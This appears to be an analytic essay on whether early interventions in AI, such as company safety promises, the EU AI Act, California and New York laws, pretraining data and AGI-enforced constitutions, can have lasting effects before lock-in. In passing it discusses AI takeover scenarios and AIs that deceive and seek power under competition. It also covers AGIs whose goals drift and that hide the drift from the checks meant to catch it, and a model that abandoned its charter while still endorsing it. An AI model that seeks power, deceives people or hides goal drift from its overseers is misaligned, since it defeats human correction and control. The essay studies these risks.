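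More than twenty companies have signed the code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are weak evidence that the Act changed what companies do, because several signatories already had voluntary safety frameworks with many of the same measures. Better evidence would be a precaution that a company introduced because of the code and applied worldwide. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and the high-risk duties have not started, so the Act may still have a larger effect on products.

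The EU's data protection law of 2016 set a precedent for a de jure effect. It inspired privacy laws in many places, including California, and many people expected the AI Act to do the same, as Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the Act does for high-risk uses, but the American laws on the most advanced models have a different origin.

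### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, trace the law to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then commissioned a report on how to regulate advanced AI, and the new law, according to its text, draws on that report's principles. Singer was one of the report's lead writers.

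New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill differed markedly from California's SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment of March 2026 brought it closely into line with SB 53. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. An early law did shape a later one here, but it was California's rather than the EU's.

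The American laws still resemble the European rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, including American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

Small differences suggest that the Americans did not copy their rules from the EU. The American threshold for training computation is ten times the European one, and CSIS traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order. Computer science doesn't dictate an exact threshold, so a shared number would have suggested a shared source. The laws also define danger differently. California's covers catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, while the EU's rules extend to large-scale manipulation and violations of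 rights.

The common features more likely come from the companies' own frameworks and the promises they made in Seoul, which influenced legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. If so, the laws are alike because they had some of the same sources, which is also why many language models are alike. The EU did have some influence on the American debate. According to CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Apple, Amazon and Meta, some legislators wanted New York to go beyond the AI Act by requiring outside audits. The final New York law doesn't require them, although a similar law in Illinois does.

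### How a law differs from a promise

Unlike Anthropic's promise to pause, a law also binds a company's rivals, at least those that sell in the same market. SB 53 falls somewhere between the two. A company has to follow its published framework but may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, though the company can still withdraw the promise by announcing the change.

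Laws are also harder to undo than a company's own policy. The Omnibus needed a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the governments, which took eight months. Talks broke down in spring 2026, and without a deal the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August as planned. The Omnibus took effect six days before that deadline. The delay is now hard to undo for the same reason, since restoring the earlier dates would also need a majority.

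American state laws are more exposed, because Congress can override them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace them with a light national law. A national law could erase what California and New York have done, but it could also spread their approach to every state, since CSIS reports that the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill.

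Being hard to change becomes a weakness in a law when technology outgrows its categories. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the AI Act's rules for advanced AI cover "models", not systems, and rely on the amount of computation used in training. These rules fit less well if developers make progress in other ways, such as by giving a model more time to compute each answer. An industry group quoted by Euronews complains instead that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is outdated and should be higher.

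The Commission can change that number without a new law, unless Parliament or the governments object. Changing a category is much harder. Agreement on general-purpose AI came two years after Slovenia's first suggestion, even though the Act was still a draft being negotiated. AI agents may already be the next gap. Companies now use them for much of their work, but the Omnibus puts them under "other emerging AI technologies" in its list of technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems.

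## Institutions enforced by advanced AI

All the company policies and laws described so far depend on people who can change their minds, retire or lose elections. The European Union, for example, took three years to agree on its AI Act and amended it two years later. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could support institutions that do not depend on people in this way. The largest claims about how long early intervention could last rest on his argument.

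### The wash-out objection and MacAskill's reply

People who accept the wash-out objection often make an exception for human extinction, because it is permanent. They see preventing it as the only reliable way to affect the distant future. MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that extinction is less special than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If each of these had a 50% chance, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly change which civilisation lives here, and anyone who cares about that already judges some civilisations to be better than others. They have little reason to ignore events that determine which group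 of people is in charge.

The objection rests on history, in which almost nothing has stayed the same for long. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. Change could likewise stop if its causes did, and he thinks advanced AI could remove the main ones.

Institutions change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. But AIs need not age, and new medicine might let people live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Institutions also change because children only partly inherit their parents' values, but developers will choose the preferences of the AIs they build, and AIs may come to outnumber people. New technologies upset the existing order too, though this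 would happen less often as a civilisation ran out of things to invent. Finally, institutions fall when rivals conquer or outcompete them, which would end if one power dominated the world or if defence became much easier than attack.

Engineers might overcome death and imperfect inheritance within a single institution, but removing rivals depends on what everyone else does.

### A constitution enforced by an AGI

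*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes the most detailed mechanism. In MacAskill's version, a country, company or alliance that already dominates the world militarily takes four steps to make a constitution last forever.

The first step is to train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. This assumes that developers can give an AI a precise and lasting goal, and can tell whether they have succeeded. They cannot reliably do either today. For example, the model that assigned crews to trading voyages largely stopped following its charter but continued to endorse it. The constitution will also have to cover situations its writers never imagined, so the AGI needs both the text and the right way to interpret it.

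Next, the dominant power lets the AGI enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, all military and police AIs might have to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI, and stop anyone from building armed machines with other loyalties. Preventing this would require surveillance. This step assumes that machines already do the work of soldiers and police, so people cannot resist by refusing orders. Unlike OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, a government with a fully automated army would not need anyone's cooperation. This step also assumes that the rulers are willing to give up their ability to change the rules.

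The third step is to store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no war or accident can destroy them all. This is the most realistic part of the plan, because computers already copy files exactly. But it assumes that nobody can tamper with most of the copies at once, and that there will always be working hardware to run them.

The AGIs that do the daily work will keep learning, and their goals may drift. So the last step is to reload the original from time to time and have it examine them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Lenski's laboratory does something similar when it restarts a contaminated population from a frozen sample. The original acts like the fixed target in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, pulling every deviation back. But it must understand a world that has changed since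 its training and detect drift in newer systems, which may be more capable and may hide the drift. The checks will also preserve any mistake the original makes in interpreting the constitution.

Even a very reliable institution is not permanent if its risk of failure stays constant. With a 0.1% chance of collapse each year, a constitution has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk must be below about one in 1.4 million.

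### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need to be that reliable at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts 10 years, they have a 35% chance of keeping power for a century and practically no chance of keeping it for ten thousand years. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, they have a 35% chance of keeping power for 10,230 years, the total length of ten periods.

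The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build a permanent institution. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have passed it. Some of their values have survived in modified form for more than two centuries. Those values could last far longer if the United States is the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and then builds them into institutions enforced by AGI. But each extension of power has to succeed before the previous one ends, and most dynasties have failed at some stage.

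MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A fall of a third reduces the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain. The estimate is his personal judgement, given without a calculation.

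### Permanence for bad values

The same four steps would work for a tyrant's constitution. MacAskill thinks that people who seize total power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that dictators rarely have to face opposing arguments. Their subjects might not object, because the regime could design new people and AIs to approve of it. Making widely shared values permanent could be dangerous too. If the leaders of 1700 could have fixed the values of later generations, many would have made them accept slavery.

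Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

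MacAskill also warns that a world government could emerge without anyone planning one. Whoever builds superintelligence must decide whose instructions it follows, and the most obvious choice is the project's governing board. If superintelligence makes its owner more powerful than everyone else, that board will decide what happens to the world next, including whether to hand power back.

### Hanson's doubts

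In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responds to an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He objects that immortality is not enough to produce stable values or a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it and it still decays. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time.

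The stored original is a partial answer to the point about values, since firms and nations have nothing like it. But the world still changes around an exact copy, which is one reason old software stops working.

Hanson's doubt about a takeover is harder to answer. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is an AI improving itself so fast that it soon exceeds the abilities of all humanity combined, and he considers this unlikely. In a later essay, MacAskill argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI progress keeps accelerating. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down. Even so, if several rivals reached that point at about the same time, none of them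 would automatically control the world.

MacAskill's book favoured institutions strong enough to limit competition between value systems while people work out what a good future would be. Hanson also sees a danger in this remedy, because he expects such a powerful central body to make values converge much faster than competition would.

### Selection instead of choice

If no single power takes over, competition may take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future".

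Farming may have spread in this way. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win territorial fights with hunter-gatherers, who had to move away, die or start farming. A band determined to keep hunting could delay the change only in its own valley.

Assadi describes three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a lasting advantage for defence over attack. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

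P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of the three has a 40% chance at its step, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 22%, assuming that humanity survives. Lowering this minimum to 1% would require a chance of about 78% for each. The true probability could be higher than the minimum, because even a world government might fail to control competition.

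MacAskill and Assadi expect opposite effects from an end to technological change. MacAskill expects it to protect rulers from surprises. Assadi thinks so many uncompetitive practices survive today because rapid change alters the requirements for success before selection can eliminate them. Once technology stopped changing, selection would have time to do so. Which effect is stronger depends on whether any rivals remain when technological change ends.

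Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AIs in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI models vary, developers reuse what worked in earlier ones, and the most useful models spread furthest. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that gain power and deceive people when doing so benefits the AIs. One reply is that people can select AIs for obedience, as they did with dogs. This works only as long as people can reject a more capable but less obedient AI without falling too far behind their competitors.

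If regular checks kept an AGI to its original goal, it would not evolve in this way, because selection needs variation. But selection could still act between institutions. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought until one wiped out another. In such a contest, an institution that could never change its constitution might lose to one that could.

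People could also lose control without any fighting or AI rebellion, through steps that may each seem sensible to whoever takes them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, companies and states will have less reason to respond to what people want. Some governments that live on oil revenue already neglect their citizens for a similar reason.

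People who owned the AIs, or could vote on how governments used them, would keep some influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would gradually lose this influence, because organisations that hand more decisions to AI would outcompete those that hand over fewer. An early law protecting people's interests could then remain law after voters had lost the means to enforce it.

### Whether competition ends

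Both sides could accept that AI makes values easier to preserve and still disagree about whether competition will end. Assadi's three conditions are also the main ways competition could end.

**One dominant power.** The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. Assadi points out that a similar acceleration might now take a country from 15% to 95%. But several countries could accelerate together, and weapons can offset a large difference in wealth. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

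**Binding agreement.** Two countries could build AGIs to enforce a treaty between them, but each would have to verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty. Assadi illustrates the difficulty with a 2015 programming contest based on a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty. Entrants wrote software that was supposed to confirm that an object was a real warhead, but they had to hide a way to cheat. The winning program looked honest but accepted objects containing very little nuclear material.

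Enforcement could also be oppressive. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced AI. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That probably overstates what a ban would require today, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which inspectors could monitor without watching everyone. The objection would be stronger if training became much cheaper.

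**Strong defence.** Groups that can easily defend themselves don't need to rule their rivals to be safe from them. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. MacAskill suggests that settlements around other stars might be just as hard to conquer, in which case the first division of the stars among groups could last indefinitely. The islanders' isolation ended when ships improved, so a defensive advantage lasts only until someone invents a better means of attack.

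### How soon AGI might arrive

The date of AGI affects how much of an early difference is left for an institution to preserve. If an effect has a half-life of two years, about 70% of it remains after one year but only about 1% after 13. AGI forecasts from late 2026 cover that whole range.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

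Their main new evidence came from METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR guessed that AI might now be responsible for 80% of the extra speed, which would mean AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

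Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Ege Erdil, a Mechanize founder who argues that the future of AI is already written, expects it to take longer. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040.

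In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that AI may improve more slowly in fields where data are harder to collect. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as an important cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, and their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates the total effect, because OpenAI asked them to compare current models with an older one rather than with no AI.

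In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the process by which AI helps improve AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate predates METR's findings, and forecasters have more often underestimated recent progress than overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that even AI experts had expected too little progress. But scenarios of very rapid progress have been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

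Tadepalli also gives evidence on whether one company is likely to pull away from the rest. If better internal models gave their owners a growing lead, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but its newest public models have caught up. DeepMind's internal models may still be weaker, and a lead could grow faster once AI does most of the research. So far, though, AI has advanced very quickly without any one company pulling away.

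## What the cases share and where they differ

Rivalry could destroy an institution enforced by AGI, just as it eroded some of the companies' promises. Most of the other cases also involve a pressure that makes separate histories converge and something that resists that pressure.

| Case | Early difference | What pulled outcomes together | What held them apart | What lasted | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
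| Bacteria | Chance mutations in twelve identical populations | Selection for growth on glucose | Mutations whose effects depended on earlier ones | Citrate use in one population | 82,500 generations |
| Ancient proteins | Different starting sequences | Selection for the same binding | Interactions between mutations | Different sequences, and different functions within reach | Four days in the laboratory, after up to hundreds of millions of years apart |
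| Animals and plants | Different ancestors | Similar ways of life | Inherited anatomy | Internal construction, such as the wiring of eyes | 40 million years for anoles, over 500 million for eyes |
| Body plans | Basic layout of early animals | Shared ways of life, such as fast swimming | Dependent steps in development, and perhaps full niches | The layout, but not size or diet | About 500 million years |
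| Technologies | Which design led at first | Common science and demand | Adoption that reinforced itself | Track gauge, keyboard, type of reactor | Decades to more than a century |
| Retrained networks | Random seed | The same data and scoring | Events early in training | Region of weights, and some rules for unfamiliar cases | One training run |
| Values taught early | Text about how AIs behave | Later training with other rewards | Later training that supported the value or ignored it | From most of the effect to almost none | Until the end of post-training |
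| Company promises | Voluntary limits | Fear of losing ground | Legal control, reputation, imitation | Published safety policies | 29 months for Anthropic's promise to pause |
| The AI Act | Risk levels proposed in 2021 | Cost, lobbying, late standards | The majorities needed to amend a law | The basic design, but not the dates | Five years so far |
| Institutions enforced by AGI | Who writes the constitution | Rivals and drifting goals | A stored original and an end to rivalry | Nothing yet, since nobody has built one | Possibly without limit |

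Selection and competition mostly erased the differences they acted on. Selection brought the bacteria to similar fitness and the BCL-2 proteins to the same binding properties, but their mutations still differed. Competition acted on the most burdensome commitments. It helped to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties and to remove Anthropic's promise to pause, while less burdensome parts, such as published frameworks and a scheme of four risk levels, survived.

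The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Researchers have repeated the experiments on bacteria, proteins and small neural networks many times, so they know what else could have happened. Body plans and the AI Act have only one history each, and a feature that lasts in a single history may never have had a serious alternative. Gould saw this problem in his own argument about the Burgess Shale. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes him as admitting that a traditionalist could accept the early loss of so many animals and still insist that "the losers were chaff, and predictably doomed". Long survival alone therefore doesn't prove that early intervention could have changed the result.

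### What erases an early difference

A difference fades fastest when selection acts directly on it. Xie and colleagues measured this effect in human BCL-2. When they selected only for binding to BID, its usual partner, and ignored NOXA binding, roughly 0.1 to 1% of the viruses in each of the four populations gained the ability to bind NOXA. When they selected against NOXA binding, such viruses were about 100,000 times rarer.

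Training has a similar effect on values. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a language model trained on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassion towards animals. They trained one copy further on general requests for help and another on programming. The original model scored 60% on a test of compassion. The programming copy scored 65%, not a significant change, while the copy trained on general requests fell to 36%. A likely reason is that everyday advice draws on much the same parts of the model as moral advice, and programming doesn't.

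Reinforcement learning did more damage, even with programming tasks. On a larger test in many languages, the average score fell from about 44% for the original model to 30% after training on programming and 15% after training for helpfulness. The English test had only 30 questions and a single AI model graded the answers, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

The method of later training also affects how much opposition a preference can withstand. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of a model on survey answers, in mixtures ranging from all typical Democratic answers to all typical Republican ones, and then trained every copy again. When the second round used example answers, a roughly even mixture made any copy neutral. When it used comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer, an even mixture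 left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. In some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture made certain copies neutral.

When rivals can easily copy a company's work, they catch up and the company loses its lead. But if they copy a feature the company introduced early, that feature spreads, and only the difference between the companies disappears. Once several companies had safety frameworks like Anthropic's, comparing them could no longer reveal Anthropic's influence, although the industry might have looked different without it. Comparing competitors can therefore make an intervention seem to have failed even when its effect lasted.

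When something is cheap to replace, people can discard it instead of repairing it. Each of the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, or 20 hours on a thousand of them. Leading models take far more computing, but companies still replace them often. Changing a country's track gauge, by contrast, means rebuilding railways that people are using.

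### What makes an early difference last

A feature can become entrenched quickly. *Pleiotropic mutational effects on function and stability constrain the antigenic evolution* describes a mutation that appeared in 2020 in the protein influenza uses to enter cells. The mutation soon spread through one of the main human strains. Two later mutations, which help the virus evade immunity, work properly only when it is present. Reversing the 2020 mutation in a more recent virus severely impairs entry into cells.

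A feature can become indispensable without being an improvement. *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes* explains how this can happen in an enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide. An extra part joins a group of proteins that works without it, and the group later loses the ability to work without it. An AI company could come to need outside evaluators in the same way if it relied on them and let its own testing team shrink.

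But an early advance can vanish if nobody builds on it. Drago mentions a primitive analogue computer that Greeks made in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nothing of similar complexity appeared again until at least the fourteenth century.

Self-reinforcing adoption can preserve a choice before much depends on it, but only if the intervention comes before a rival is well ahead. Timing therefore matters more with self-reinforcing adoption than with entrenchment, where a feature can start out optional and become essential much later.

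Early choices also last when people can't find, or can't reach, anything much better. According to Clancy, where inventors started matters less once they have searched most of the useful possibilities. AI that can search for new designs with little effort should therefore help inferior technical choices get replaced sooner. It would do less to change an early choice of values, because people don't agree on how to judge which values are better.

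A costly feature can survive if there is no competition or if every competitor bears the same cost. A law can impose the same cost on every seller in a market, though it may still leave them at a disadvantage to companies elsewhere.

### How far evolution is a guide to AI

Kelly treats simultaneous inventions as the technological equivalent of convergent evolution. Blount and colleagues are more cautious about such comparisons because natural selection "has no clear analog in human history". Competition between companies is the closest equivalent, but it acts on a handful of firms over a few years, and their managers can change course without any firm going bankrupt.

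Foresight generally gives early action more leverage. Governments subsidised solar panels long before they were competitive, whereas selection can't favour a mutation for its future benefits. But engineers can also plan a way out of an inferior design, so they will escape it more easily than a population of bacteria escapes a low fitness peak. People must also be able to predict whether a lasting change will help or harm, because they have no reason to make one that is equally likely to do either. In the argument he published with Forethought, MacAskill requires an effect both to last and to change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction.

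Copying between lineages is rare in animals, common in bacteria and constant among AI developers. This weakens any intervention that relies on one company staying ahead and strengthens any that works by setting an example. It can also spread traits that nobody meant to copy. Liu and colleagues used models with political preferences to teach smaller ones, two of which came from different model families. The preferences carried over even though the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions.

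Developers can discard a model's weights and start again, which an animal lineage can't do with its body plan, so early interventions in a model have less leverage. But starting again doesn't change the customers, laws and rival companies outside the model.

Intervention has more leverage when there are few actors, because a single decision can affect a large part of the industry. Drago argues that so few people can advance the leading models that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. Persuading a few dozen such people, or a few chief executives, is more feasible than persuading a whole economy. But one of them can also undo what the others agreed.

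AI's history has happened only once, which makes early leverage harder to use. Blount and colleagues warn that explanations based on adaptive landscapes can be circular, because biologists usually infer the shape of a landscape from the outcomes they want to explain. Biologists can at least repeat their experiments with new populations, but nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI to find out whether its founding mattered. Developers can repeat the training of small models, but not the competition between companies or the response of governments.

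### Fading against lock-in

A simple model shows how much of a fading difference might survive until something makes it permanent. Suppose an intervention shifts some outcome by 10 points and the effect halves every two years (these numbers are invented). Without lock-in, about 0.01 points remain after 20 years.

Now suppose that lock-in can arrive at any time, with the same chance *h* per year however long people have already waited. The average wait is then 1/h. The probability that it arrives in a short interval dt around time *t* is he^(−ht)dt, and at that moment a share e^(−αt) of the difference is left, where α is the rate of fading. Multiplying these and adding up over all possible times gives

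expected share preserved = ∫₀^∞ he^(−ht) × e^(−αt) dt = h/(h + α)

Each bit of the difference can either disappear, at rate α, or become permanent, at rate h. The formula gives the chance that it becomes permanent first.

A half-life of two years makes α about 0.347. If the mean wait for lock-in is four years, h is 0.25, and the expected share is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.347), or about 42%. On average, 4.2 of the 10 points become permanent. With a mean wait of 20 years, the share is about 13%.

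| Half-life of the effect | Preserved if the mean wait is 4 years | Preserved if the mean wait is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | 3% |
| 2 years | 42% | 13% |
| 10 years | 78% | 42% |
| 50 years | 95% | 78% |

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. With a half-life of two years and a mean wait of 20, lock-in has an even chance of taking more than about 14 years, by which time less than 1% of the difference is left. The expected benefit of such a short-lived effect depends mostly on early lock-in, since about 80% of the benefit comes from the 18% of cases in which lock-in arrives within four years.

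The formula also depends on several strong assumptions:

- **The yearly chance of lock-in stays constant.** If lock-in were certain to come after exactly four years, 25% would survive instead of 42%, because there would be no chance of it coming sooner.
- **The effect fades at a steady rate.** A law that holds for ten years and is then repealed doesn't behave like this.
- **Lock-in preserves the difference exactly as it stands.** In a contest with one winner, a remaining advantage of one point could decide everything or nothing.
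- **The intervention doesn't change when lock-in comes.** This is false for any attempt to delay AGI.
- **One lock-in settles the matter.** MacAskill thinks that individual countries could lock in their own institutions before any power dominated the world, so the wait might differ from one country to another.

### Three interventions compared

**Delaying a capability** is subject to most of the conditions that erase early differences. If the capability is profitable, rivals have a direct incentive to get it, and they can copy it or develop it themselves. Once the capability arrives, the delay matters only through what people did with the extra time.

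Drago gives one reason to think this could be a lot. Companies have more incentive to build AI that assists workers while those workers still earn and spend money. If automation comes first, the market for such tools may shrink until they can no longer compete. A delay would give the tools more time to become established.

But delaying lock-in also gives other early effects longer to fade. In the model above, raising the mean wait from four years to six lowers the share preserved from 42% to 32%. Delay therefore makes sense for people who will use the time to create something durable, and it has to last long enough for them to do so. For the AI Act, that took about three years.

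**Shaping pretraining data** can have a lasting effect on a model if later training leaves the chosen values alone or rewards them. Starting early may also make a preference more robust. Liu and colleagues compared models that all ended up favouring Republican answers. One way of altering their weights flipped 36% of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage of training, but only 20% in models that had favoured Republican answers from the start. Some of this gap may reflect a stronger final preference in the second group.

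The best time to add the data is still uncertain. Late additions worked almost as well for Tice and colleagues, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found an advantage in teaching values from the first token. Models taught this way ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while all the other models in the comparison ranked learning and creativity highest. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues counted harmful choices, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* looked at how models rank their values.

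Competition could still push developers to drop such data if it makes models less capable. In the tests by Tice and colleagues, average scores on seven benchmarks fell by about four percentage points when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and by two when they appeared only at the end. The team couldn't afford to repeat the runs, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to chance. Developers would also have to include the documents again whenever they trained a new model from scratch. They would be more likely to do so if the documents were in a public collection that many companies used than if one company kept them private.

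**A rule that binds all developers** changes the target for every competitor at once, so its effect can last until someone repeals it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a rule has a 5% chance of repeal each year. If the mean wait for lock-in is four years, the rule has about an 83% chance of still being in force when lock-in arrives. With a mean wait of 20 years, the chance is about 49%.

However, a rule can stay in force and have little effect if the technology changes and no longer fits the rule's categories. Rules are also easiest to weaken before companies, courts and customers have adapted to them, and the AI Act's high-risk duties are still at that stage.
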